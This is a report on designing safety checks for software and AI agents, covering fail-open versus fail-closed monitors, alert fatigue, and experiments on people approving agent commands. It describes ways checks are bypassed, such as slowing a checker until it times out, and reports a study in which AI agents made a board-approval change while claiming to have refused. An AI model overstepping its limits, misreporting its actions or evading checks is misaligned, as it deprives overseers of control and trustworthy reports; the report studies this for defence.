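# Safety Tooling Designed Not to Get in the Way of Work

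## Monitors, logs and verifiers, and what happens when they fail

In software, a safety check is any monitor, log or verifier meant to catch or record harmful actions. Banks, hospitals and software companies have used them for decades, and companies now also attach them to AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out, for example by running commands on a computer. A safety check is a program too, so it can crash, run slowly or be missing because of an error in a settings file. Someone has to decide in advance what the main program does when that happens, and users who don't decide get the default chosen by the tool's makers.

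A monitor watches activity and raises a warning when something looks wrong. For example, a program that messages an engineer when a website's error rate jumps is a monitor. The US standards body NIST defines a log as "a record of the events occurring within an organization's systems and networks"; the list of recent sign-ins that an email provider shows its users comes from a log. A verifier tests an action or result against a rule and reports whether it passes, as a phone does when it checks an app's digital signature before installing it. These jobs overlap, since a monitor may read a log and a verifier may write to one. Programmers also use verifiers on their own work, for example to scan every code change for security holes. *DevSecOps* is the practice of building security checks into the automated steps that teams use to write, test and release software.

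### Attaching a check as a sidecar

A *sidecar* is a check that runs beside the main program as a separate component, so the program can run without it. In its guidance for software architects, Microsoft describes a sidecar as a component that attaches to a parent application and starts and ends with it, and gives monitoring and logging as typical uses.

*Design patterns for container-based distributed systems*, a 2016 paper by two Google engineers, Burns and Oppenheimer, describes a web server paired with a "logsaver" that copies the server's logs from the local disk to a storage cluster. Among the benefits it lists are that the logsaver can run on spare processor time, which keeps the server's replies fast, and that the server can keep serving pages if the logsaver fails. Almost everyone would want this for logs that help engineers find slow pages. But if the log is the only record of who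 deleted a customer's files, the same design lets deletions continue unrecorded when the logsaver fails.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source toolkit for collecting measurements from running software, is designed on the stated assumption that users would rather lose data than have the toolkit significantly change how their application behaves. A check built on that assumption is *best-effort*, meaning that it runs when it can, with no guarantee that it ran and no consequence if it didn't.

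A *binding* check can stop an action, either by rejecting it or by failing to return a result. The strictest form is the *reference monitor*, which the NIST control text on the CSF Tools' *AC-25* page requires to be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test. A check that runs in a separate component, such as a sidecar, can still be binding rather than best-effort, because the main program can wait for its result. Microsoft's guidance includes sidecars that sit in the path of network traffic and enforce policy on it.

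### A checker with two seconds to answer

Suppose a small company asks an AI agent to free space on its server. The agent works inside a *harness*, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) defines as the program around a language model that turns its replies into actions. The agent proposes a command to delete a folder called "old-exports". Before running any command, the harness sends it to a separate checker, which looks the folder up in a list of protected folders and must answer within two seconds. This check is *synchronous* because it finishes before the action happens. An *asynchronous* check would run during or after the deletion.

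The checker approves the deletion after a third of a second, and the harness deletes the folder. The approval was a mistake if "old-exports" held the only copy of last year's invoices and nobody had put it on the list. Such a mistake counts toward the checker's *false negative rate*, the share of harmful actions that it misses.

If the checker rejects the deletion, the harness leaves the folder alone and gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for something else to delete. Rejecting the deletion of a folder that really is junk adds to the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless actions that the checker flags. Whether the check fails open or closed doesn't matter in this case, because the harness has an answer to act on.

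Suppose the server is busy and the checker doesn't answer within two seconds. If the check *fails open*, the harness runs the command anyway and deletes the folder. The checker may reject the command half a second later, but the folder is already gone. If the check *fails closed*, the harness refuses the command, even if nobody needed the folder. The disk stays full, and the agent tries again or reports that it is stuck. If the agent runs 400 commands a day and the checker times out on one in 200, then two commands a day either run unchecked or don't run at all, depending on the setting. Failing open also lets anyone who can slow the checker down, perhaps with a very long command, get past it.

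In the last case, whoever installed the checker mistyped its path, so the harness looks for a file that does not exist. If the check fails open, the harness runs the deletion and every command after it. An error line may appear somewhere, but the agent's work looks as it would if the checker had approved everything, so the typo could last for months. If the check fails closed, the harness refuses the first command, even if it only lists files, and the company finds out within minutes. It then corrects the path or, if it is in a hurry, removes the checker. The mistake is common enough that Anthropic warns users about it in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, and offers a setting that blocks the action when a check cannot start.

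The checker can also be a person. Joshi lists three options for when a harness asks for approval and nobody replies: deny the request after a set time, wait indefinitely, or wait indefinitely and send one reminder. Waiting indefinitely keeps the command from running, as failing closed would, although nobody has refused it.

Security engineers have tended to treat failing open as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, traces it to a wish to "fail functional" and so keep administration and support costs down. But failing closed can also cause harm. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a supervising layer for AI agents that control robots, which fails closed by default, and cautions that halting may itself cause failures in time-critical operations. The older phrase "fail safe" obscures this difficulty. NIST's *fail safe* entry defines it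 to include a shutdown that prevents damage to specified things but might still cause a security compromise. For example, a door that unlocks in a power cut lets people escape a fire but doesn't keep burglars out. "Fail open" and "fail closed" are clearer because they describe only whether the action goes ahead.

### How a check can exist and still not bind

An installed check fails most plainly when the system skips it on error, as the harness did after the typo. A check can also work perfectly but run too late. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews sessions after they end, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. It examines the agents' actions together with their reasoning, so it is partly a case of *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which a model or a person reads an AI system's written reasoning to spot misbehaviour. The review comes too late to stop a command, but it can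 lead to repairs and better rules.

The delay matters more when no one can undo the act. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes enforcing a rule at the moment of action only when the event is visible beforehand, the rule is definite enough to apply, people can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, intercept each proposed tool call and then pass it, block it or send it back with corrections. If the agent runs out of retries, the guardrail blocks the call for good and alerts a person.

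Some checks run early enough to stop a problem but only warn about it. In Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, the same detection can either block a program or only report it. An administrator can apply the security rules in *Pod Security Admission* in three modes. "Enforce" rejects a program that breaks the rules, "audit" lets it through and adds a note to the log, and "warn" lets it through and shows the user a message. In the last two modes, any protection depends on somebody reading the note or message and acting on it.

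A warning that holds up work is a *soft stop* if the user can dismiss it on the spot and a *hard stop* if not. Dismissing a warning after it appears is an *override*. *Suppression* means switching the warning off in advance, for one line of code, one rule or a whole system. People are more tempted to do either when they have *alert fatigue*, which means they pay less attention to alerts after seeing many that need no action.

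Another limit is *coverage*, the share of relevant activity that a check examines. Kubernetes lets administrators exempt particular users or groups of programs. For exempt requests all three modes are off, so the system neither blocks the program nor records the violation. An exemption can also cover more people than it appears to, because most programs on such a system are started by an automatic controller, and exempting the controller's account in effect exempts everyone who can give it work. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) lists bypass as a failure that its own design cannot prevent. For example, a controller that guards the normal payment route cannot check a payment made through a direct database edit.

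The hardest failure to notice is a check that still runs on schedule but no longer receives the evidence it needs. Bhadane and colleagues give an insurance example in which a program finds three separate exceptions to the underwriting guidelines in an application, and an AI agent condenses them into "one material issue". If the system keeps only that summary, the controller cannot compare it with the facts and has to base its verdict on the agent's wording. Evidence can also go out of date. In another of their examples, an agent approves a claim for $4,800 under a rule that requires senior review from $5,000 upwards. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, so a payment system that checks only whether an approval exists will pay the claim without the senior review it now requires.

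These two cases are illustrations, but Khurdi (2026) measured one in *No Task Fails Every Time*. He had AI agents work repeatedly on simulated business databases and compared each database before and after the run. Models from one family made a change that required a board's approval while saying they had refused to make it. A grader that reads only the transcript scores those runs as safe refusals, because the damage shows up only in the databases.

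### Interruption and behaviour on failure

A check has two properties that people often treat as one when they call it "strict" or "lightweight": how much it interrupts normal work when everything functions, and what happens to the action when the check itself fails. The two-second checker hardly interrupts anyone as long as it answers in a third of a second, and one setting decides whether it fails open or closed.

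Logging is a good example of safety tooling kept separate from work, because people don't have to do anything for their actions to be recorded. The NIST control on logging failures, on the CSF Tools' *AU-5* page, lets each organisation choose how to respond, for example by overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system or stopping recording. Microsoft's *Audit* documentation describes a Windows setting that halts the computer if it cannot record a security event, typically because the log is full and is not set to be overwritten. An administrator must then sign in, clear the log and reset the option. Users notice nothing until the computer halts, but the abrupt halt can damage data, and an attacker can cause one deliberately by flooding the log.

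| | Fails open | Fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely interrupts normal work | A log saver that can crash while the web server carries on | The Windows setting that halts the computer when it cannot write to the security log |
| Often interrupts normal work | A prompt that asks a person to approve every command, but lets commands run if the prompt crashes | The same prompt, except that a crash blocks the command |

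A check that fails closed can therefore be unobtrusive and still binding, provided it seldom breaks, since every breakdown stops the work. The prompt that fails open is the worst of the four, because it takes up people's time whenever it works and gives no protection when it crashes. The two-second checker can reject a deletion under either setting while it is running, but only failing closed also blocks the deletion when the checker doesn't respond.

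The question is whether safety checks that must never interrupt anyone predictably become best-effort features, or whether developers can keep them binding. Checks that block too much deserve equal attention, because they can do harm themselves or lead people to remove them. The evidence comes from theory, controlled experiments, the documented defaults of shipped software, usage records, surveys and interviews, incident reports, AI laboratories' accounts of their own monitoring, and the measured effects of redesigned checks.

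## Why theory expects checks to become optional, and where it disagrees

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, published eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a much later review, treats theirs as the classic list. Two of them, "fail-safe defaults" and "psychological acceptability", can lead a designer to opposite choices.

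Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless some rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder favour this because it makes mistakes easier to notice. Someone mistakenly left off a list of permissions can't get in and complains, so the mistake is soon noticed, whereas someone mistakenly left off a list of prohibitions gets in, and normal use gives no sign of it. The principle covers missing rules rather than crashed checkers, but the same reasoning favours failing closed for the checker with the mistyped path.

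Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder were again worried about mistakes, because someone who has to translate what he wants protected into an unfamiliar notation will get it wrong. Cryptosmith also interprets the principle as matching the user's mental model. Neither reading requires that a check never interrupt anyone, although designers can easily stretch the principle that far.

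The principle that a system should refuse access by default can conflict with the principle that it should be acceptable to its users. Suppose a hospital installs a records system that refuses by default, and nobody remembers to list the night pharmacists. On the first night they can't open any charts. Their complaints expose the mistake, as Saltzer and Schroeder intended, but people annoyed by refusals are also the ones who ask for the check to be removed. An administrator who has taken ten such calls in a week may give every employee access to everything, which makes the system acceptable to its users but leaves it protecting very little.

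Saltzer and Schroeder were strict about some shortcuts that are now common. They wanted the system to check every access, and they were sceptical of remembering an earlier approval to save time. They thought a safeguard that users can bypass had little value as protection. By that standard, most soft stops would offer little protection against a determined person. They also doubted that a record of break-ins could replace prevention, since a clever attacker can erase the record. But they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and gave no method for choosing between two that conflict.

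### Pressure on the people around a check

Jens Rasmussen, who had spent decades studying industrial accidents at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) how safety measures can weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. He pictured work as moving within a space with three edges: bankruptcy, a workload that staff refuse, and the limit of safe operation. Managers try to cut costs and staff try to save effort, and both pressures push work toward the safety limit. Work drifts that way as people try small changes from day to day and keep the ones that save time.

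Dangerous industries usually protect themselves with several layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't cause an accident. Rasmussen pointed out that when somebody skips one layer, nothing visible happens, because the others still work. Whether skipping it was safe depends on what people in other departments have skipped, which that person can't see. He concluded that layered defences are likely to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates. His main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. People in different places had made decisions about passenger numbers, truck loads, timetables and docking to save money or time, and together these decisions made the accident possible.

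A best-effort sidecar fits this description closely, because when it crashes, the people who depend on it get no signal that they have lost one of their defences.

But one weakness in Rasmussen's evidence is that he reasoned back from disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. An investigator would probably also find skipped precautions in plenty of companies that never had a disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reports a computer simulation that reproduces the drift he described. This shows that his account is internally consistent, but the modellers supplied the pressures, so the simulation isn't evidence of how strong they are in real organisations.

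Rasmussen preferred to make the limits of safe operation visible and let people practise near them, rather than have companies add stricter rules. He expected people to use up a wider safety margin, and safety campaigns to work only while somebody kept up the pressure. He suggested that working close to a known limit may be safer than demanding an excessive margin that people will erode in unpredictable ways.

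The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel described a similar pressure within a single task. His "efficiency-thoroughness trade-off" holds that people can rarely be quick and thorough at once. In his book, quoted in AeroSafety World's *Push and Pull* (2009), he writes that when demands for productivity are high, "thoroughness is reduced until the productivity goals are met". He says efficiency is likewise reduced when demands for safety are high.

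In *The ETTO Principle*, Hollnagel (2013) retells a case from a 1931 textbook about a man who lost his thumb to a circular saw. He had been told to push the board past the blade with a stick, but he used his fingers. He had done so about twenty times a day for three months, more than 1,500 times, without injury, and each safe cut gave him more reason to think the stick was a waste of time. Hollnagel also describes how air traffic controllers at Frankfurt shortened a standard radio message from about 4.7 seconds to 3. With 50 planes arriving each hour there are about 700 such messages, so saving even one second on each frees more than eleven minutes of every hour. A one-second delay in a safety check may likewise seem negligible to its designer, but it won't to someone who meets it 700 times an hour.

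Hounsgaard (2018) lists everyday excuses from Hollnagel's work, including "It will be checked later by someone else" and "It has been checked earlier by someone else". If an engineer approves a change quickly because a monitor will review it overnight, and the monitoring team skims the alerts because an engineer has already approved the change, nobody has checked it. Asynchronous checks make this kind of mistake easier because there is always a later check to point to.

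Hollnagel was writing about people. In a passage of his book that mamund (2014) posted online, he says that a machine makes this trade-off only if it is designed or programmed to. A two-second timeout that fails open is an example. Whoever set it chose speed over thoroughness in advance for every future command, whereas a person in a hurry can still notice that one command looks odd and slow down.

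Hollnagel called the trade-off normal and necessary, and warned that rules which remove the variation behind failures also remove the variation that lets everyday work succeed. Nancy Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, disagrees with the wider approach he built on this view. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) calls it "a giant step backward" and says that engineers on sophisticated projects rejected it long ago because it doesn't work. She shares its aims of flexibility and resilience but expects other methods to achieve them. Their dispute affects how much a check should block, because a check that stops unusual actions does harm every day if those actions are mostly useful improvisation.

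### The cost of paying attention

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their decisions depended on the burdens and benefits of complying, both actual and expected. The researchers proposed that employees have a limited budget for security and comply up to a threshold, beyond which compliance falls off. Employers can shift the threshold, and should use the budget where it matters most.

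According to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, the burden employees perceive matters more than the burden one could measure, and it adds up across all their tasks. A new warning therefore leaves people with less patience for the old ones, even when it is worth having on its own. Seventeen interviews can't show how large this budget of patience is or how quickly people use it up, so "budget" works better as an analogy than as a quantity.

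Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally. If an attack catches 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours recovering, the average loss is a little under one second per user per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day takes more time than it saves, even if it works perfectly.

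Advice rarely works perfectly, so his general condition is stricter. If advice lowers the yearly chance of harm by Δp, and the harm causes a loss of H, then the yearly burden of following the advice should be less than Δp × H. He applied this to phishing, in which a fake website tricks people into giving away a password. He estimated that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. At ten hours lost per victim, that averages about 2.2 minutes per user per year. Reading web addresses carefully for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, about 164 times as long.

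Herley also looked at the warnings that browsers show when a website's certificate, which vouches for its identity, is out of date or doesn't match. He found no evidence that such a warning had ever saved anyone from harm, and concluded that practically all of them were false positives. But he noted that phishing sites almost never used faulty certificates, because their makers preferred having no certificate to risking a warning. The check therefore affected attackers' behavior, a benefit that a count of true alerts doesn't include. Herley said that his result was no reason to abolish certificates.

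His calculations depend on harms being rare and modest, so they give much less reason to ignore a check when one missed action can wipe out a company's records. They also count human time, and an automatic check that delays a program for a third of a second may take none. His argument is therefore strongest against checks that ask a person to read and decide.

### When failing closed is worth it

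The same kind of sum can settle what a system should do when its check breaks. If the action goes ahead unchecked, the expected loss is the probability that it is harmful, given that the check failed, times the harm H. If the system stops the action, the cost is C, which includes the delay and the work of sorting it out. So failing closed is worth it when

P(harmful | check failed) × H > C.

Suppose C is $5 and H is $10,000. Failing closed is then better whenever more than one in 2,000 of the unchecked actions is harmful. If one action in 10,000 is harmful overall and the check fails at random, the expected loss from letting an unchecked action through is only $1, so failing open is better.

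The result changes if the check fails more often on harmful actions. Suppose it fails on 0.1% of all actions but on 2% of the harmful ones, perhaps because they involve unusual commands. Out of a million actions, 100 are harmful, and the check fails on 1,000, including two of the harmful ones. One unchecked action in 500 is now harmful, so the expected loss is $20 per unchecked action, and failing closed is clearly better. If an attacker has learnt to make the checker time out on every harmful action, all 100 are among the 1,000, and the expected loss rises to $1,000 per unchecked action. The overall failure rate is 0.1% throughout, so an engineer can't tell these cases apart from that number alone.

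The failure rate does affect how users experience the two settings. A checker that fails on 0.1% of calls leaves 1,000 of a million actions unchecked if it fails open, and nobody may notice. If it fails closed, it interrupts 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%, of 50-step tasks, which is nearly a thousand of the 20,000 tasks that a million actions make up. People running these tasks will soon notice the checker. If engineers cut its failure rate a hundredfold, it interrupts only about ten of the 20,000. The inequality is unchanged, but people have much less reason to want the check removed.

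Retrying before giving up also helps. If 980 of the 1,000 failures come from passing glitches and 20 from the command itself, one retry leaves about one of the 980 and all 20 of the others. The system then stops about 21 actions instead of 1,000, and those deserve more suspicion. Retrying doesn't help when an outage lasts all afternoon, and every task then has to wait.

### Alerts when harm is rare

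Even a check that never breaks can stop too many harmless actions. Suppose 100 of the same million actions are harmful, and a checker catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It raises 90 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only about 1.8% of its alerts are real. When harm is rare, even a small false positive rate produces far more false alarms than true ones, which is known as the base-rate problem. Catching all 100 harmful actions would raise the share of real alerts only to about 2%. With the 90% catch rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the alerts to be real.

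If each of these alerts stops the task, they interrupt about 22% of harmless 50-step tasks, compared with the 4.9% that stopped because the checker failed. A team can therefore have a good argument for failing closed and still find the check too intrusive to keep using. Someone who dismisses every alert unread will be right more than 98% of the time, but will also let through all 90 harmful actions that the checker caught.

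Reviewing alerts can still be worthwhile when few of them are real. If the harm is $10,000, investigating an alert with a 1.8% chance of being real is worth nearly $180, provided the reviewer recognises the real ones. That is far more than the $5 a review costs. If the harm is $200, the value falls to about $3.50, and ignoring the alerts becomes sensible. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is as careful with the five-thousandth alert as with the first, which Hollnagel's example of the saw operator gives us reason to doubt.

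### Who pays for a stop and who pays for a miss

So far we have added up the harms as if they all fell on one person. In practice they fall on different people at different times. When a check needlessly blocks a software release, one engineer has to stay late and knows which check to complain about. When the same check fails open and lets a harmful change through, the damage may appear months later and fall on customers, and several teams will share the blame. Most of the time there is no damage at all. Herley found a version of this in US banking, where banks usually repaid stolen money, so a customer who took trouble over security was mostly saving the bank's money. A team that adjusts its tools in response to complaints will keep loosening them, even if every complaint is fair.

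Rule-writers often face the opposite incentive. A security department may have to answer for a breach, but it doesn't have to answer for the time other people lose to its warnings. Herley calculated that an hour of every American internet user's time was worth $2.6 billion, and complained that the security profession treated it as free. He also pointed out that advice piles up because anyone who retires an old piece of it takes a risk and gains nothing. Rule-writers therefore tend to add too many checks, while the people subject to them push to make them optional. An organisation can end up with many checks, few of them binding.

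Together, these arguments can be called the *drift theory*, which holds that checks tend to become best-effort unless somebody works to keep them binding. People keep pushing to soften checks that interrupt them. A check that never interrupts anyone avoids this pressure, but nobody notices when it stops working.

### The case for interrupting less

The opposing view, which this report calls the *workaround theory*, starts from the same facts about human effort. A check protects only the work that passes through it. If it annoys people, they share passwords, copy files to personal accounts or use a tool the company doesn't know about, and the check neither stops the harm nor records it. *Comply or die is dead*, an interview study of 126 employees, reports that they saw security as conflicting with productive work and gave this as a reason for breaking the rules. The software columnist David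 Platt makes a similar point about customers in *When Security Doesn't Make Sense* (2011). He writes that users have a "hassle budget", and that when it runs out they drop the product or find a way around its security.

A weaker check can catch more harmful actions if people avoid it less. In a made-up example, a strict check catches 95% of the harmful actions it examines, but people avoid it for 40% of their work, so it catches 57% of all harmful actions. A milder check catches 80% of what it examines, but people use it for 95% of their work, so it catches 76%. The strict check would score higher in any test that sends every action through it, but it would do worse in daily use, and its logs would be missing 40% of what people did.

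The comparison assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over the work. The strict check loses less than calculated if the people who leave are mostly honest and impatient, and more if the riskiest work is also the work it delays most. For an AI agent, the question is partly technical, because an engineer may be able to close every route except the one the check guards, although the human who manages the agent can still switch the check off.

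Supporters of the workaround theory can still favour binding checks. In another passage that mamund (2014) posted, Hollnagel says that thoroughness everywhere would devastate productivity without necessarily making anyone safer, and that efficiency everywhere would put the system at risk. He suggests insisting on thoroughness where one part of a system hands over to another and a mistake would be critical. For a coding agent, that could mean strictly checking database deletions and leaving file searches unchecked. *Human aspects of cyber security* (2018) recommends making secure behaviour the default, so that acting insecurely takes more time or effort.

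The theory barely covers broken checks. A milder check that normally catches 76% of harmful actions catches none while it is down. If it fails open and nobody notices for a month, its whole advantage over the strict check may be gone. People have no reason to notice, because the check never got in their way.

### What each theory predicts

Both theories predict that people will resist checks that interrupt them, but they differ on what happens after that. Evidence that people find the checks annoying therefore can't show which theory is right.

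| Evidence | Drift theory | Workaround theory |
|---|---|---|
| What shipped software does when a check fails | Most tools fail open, including those that guard against serious harm | Tools may fail closed by default, but users switch that off where checks break often |
| A soft stop becomes a hard stop | Harmful actions fall and stay down | Harmful actions fall at first, then exemptions and outside tools multiply, or the stop itself does harm |
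| A check starts interrupting less | It catches less, and its breakdowns last longer before anyone notices | Overrides and suppressions fall, and the check catches more harm in total |
| Causes found after an accident | A check that had silently stopped running, or a warning with no power to stop anything | A check that people had switched off or avoided, or one that blocked necessary work |

The theories disagree most clearly about a check that rarely interrupts anyone, rarely breaks, and fails closed when it does break. According to the drift theory, such checks should be scarce, because they cost more to build and someone will make them fail open after the first bad outage. The workaround theory implies that they should last for years, because people have so little reason to remove them.

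## Controlled experiments on interruptions, warnings and hard stops

In an experiment, researchers decide who sees which warning, and often they also know which actions were harmful. Researchers who study records from daily use rarely have either advantage. The experiments on warnings range from studies of cockpit alarms in the 1990s to recent tests of people who approve the actions of AI agents.

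### Approving an AI agent's commands

Many coding agents ask a person for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, a program that decides which commands may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

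The classifier blocked 800 commands that people let through, and people blocked 6 that the classifier let through. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. If every command had needed approval from both the classifier and a person, they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, hardly more than the classifier blocked by itself. People blocked about 15% of the commands the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

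The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. They may have stopped reading as the session went on. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the people who saw the command late may have differed from those who saw it early, since someone who approves everything unread gets through more prompts in an hour and is more likely to reach a fiftieth. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which suggests that the later commands weren't harder to recognise.

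Anthropic sells the product, and it published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. The biggest gap is that Anthropic gives no false positive rate for the classifier in this experiment. Without that rate, the score is hard to interpret, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmation tires people out, but pointed out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands.

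People did better in a smaller experiment in which half the requests were unsafe. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed each of 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests from an agent. Many of the unsafe requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent has already copied the raw invoice rows into a report, and it asks to send that report to the auditor, who is an approved recipient. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

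| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect of the agent's steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

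Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. After adjustment, the last prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The last prompt also took twice as long as the first. For the earlier example of an agent running 400 commands a day, an extra 17 seconds per command would add almost two hours of daily reviewing.

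Even with the most basic prompt, Hossain's volunteers rejected 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The tasks and the people differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But a reviewer who finds a problem in every other request has a good reason to keep reading, and Anthropic's testers had no such reason. The volunteers probably rejected a larger share of unsafe requests than people would in daily work, where most requests are harmless.

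In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether asking users for approval less often would help. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action. A second had a model review actions automatically. The third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

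The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the participants who wrote them blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the automatic review. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. The group also didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the minutes spent writing rules.

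This is evidence against the simplest version of the workaround theory, in which people pay proper attention to prompts once there are fewer of them. It isn't decisive, because the three designs differed in several ways at once and Yan didn't test each difference separately.

Supervision can still help when the problem is visible on the screen. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents operating websites, some of which used manipulative designs. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they concentrated on the path the agent had chosen and noticed less of the rest of the page.

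### Repetition and false alarms

Anthropic's testers may have stopped reading the prompts because they had seen the same kind so often, or because the prompts had always turned out to be harmless. Other experiments come closer to separating these two causes.

Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied how people respond to repeated warnings. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, a warning listed what the app wanted permission to do. The researchers told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card. The students passed a quiz on the list, and they knew they could lose their course credit if they reviewed too many such apps.

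The students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday. Among those whose warning always looked the same, the share of risky apps they rejected fell from 87% to 55%. In a second group, chosen at random, the warning kept changing its appearance, and the share fell only to 76%. Rejections also recovered somewhat after a day or more without warnings. More than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, so the students weren't looking for something rare. But they may have learnt, like Hollnagel's saw operator, that ignoring the warning did them no harm. The analysis leaves out a further 32 students who dropped out early.

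The effect of false alarms is often called the "cry-wolf effect". In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and sounded alarms while they worked. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, and about 10% followed an all-or-none strategy.

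Matching one's response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who always responds is right 75% of the time, while a person who responds to a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). In the earlier example of a checker whose alerts are real 1.8% of the time, a person who matched that rate would respond to about one alert in 57, and so to fewer than two of the 90 real ones. That 1.8% is far below the lowest rate Bliss and his colleagues tested, and at such rates people may ignore every alert.

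False alarms can do more damage than misses. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They had to report when the gauge went out of range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, while the fourth group's gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials.

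Students took an average of 0.82 seconds to report a failure without an alarm and 0.42 seconds with the perfect alarm. The alarm that missed most failures made little difference, at 0.88 seconds. Students took 1.91 seconds with the alarm that gave false alarms, more than twice as long as with no alarm. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. They seem to have checked the gauge again after each alarm, although more than half of the alarms were true. They did worse at the joystick task even while the alarm was silent.

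The result supports the workaround theory's claim that a check can be intrusive enough to be worse than no check. But the researchers had told the students which kind of mistake to expect from the alarm. Those whose alarm missed failures kept watching the gauge and caught about 95% of the ones it missed. The experiment therefore can't show that misses are harmless when a check fails open without anyone knowing.

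*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, citing a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, puts the break-even point at a reliability of about 75%. Below that, people may do better without the aid, though they may keep relying on it. Both faulty alarms in the gauge experiment were below 75%. Reliability here is the share of all the alarm's judgements that are correct, including when it rightly stays silent, so the threshold is a poor guide when harm is rare. The checker in the earlier example is right about 99.5% of the time, but 98% of its alerts are false.

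### Warnings that people can dismiss

Two large experiments in Google's Chrome browser have since tested the certificate warnings that Herley considered almost entirely false alarms. In the first, reported in *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a warning that people would understand or, failing that, obey. They replaced the technical text with plain language, gave the safe choice a bright blue button, and put the link for continuing to the site behind another link marked "Advanced".

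For a month in 2014, a small fraction of people using pre-release Chrome saw one of several versions of a warning. People heeded the old version 30.9% of the time. The new text raised this to only 32.1% in the old layout but to 58.3% in the new one, so the layout accounted for nearly all of the increase. The new text still left people confused. In a separate survey, 49.2% chose the correct description of the danger from two options, about as many as would by guessing.

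When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. Several months later it was 61%, so novelty alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. Evidently, a soft stop can change what people do without becoming a hard stop, even if they don't understand it.

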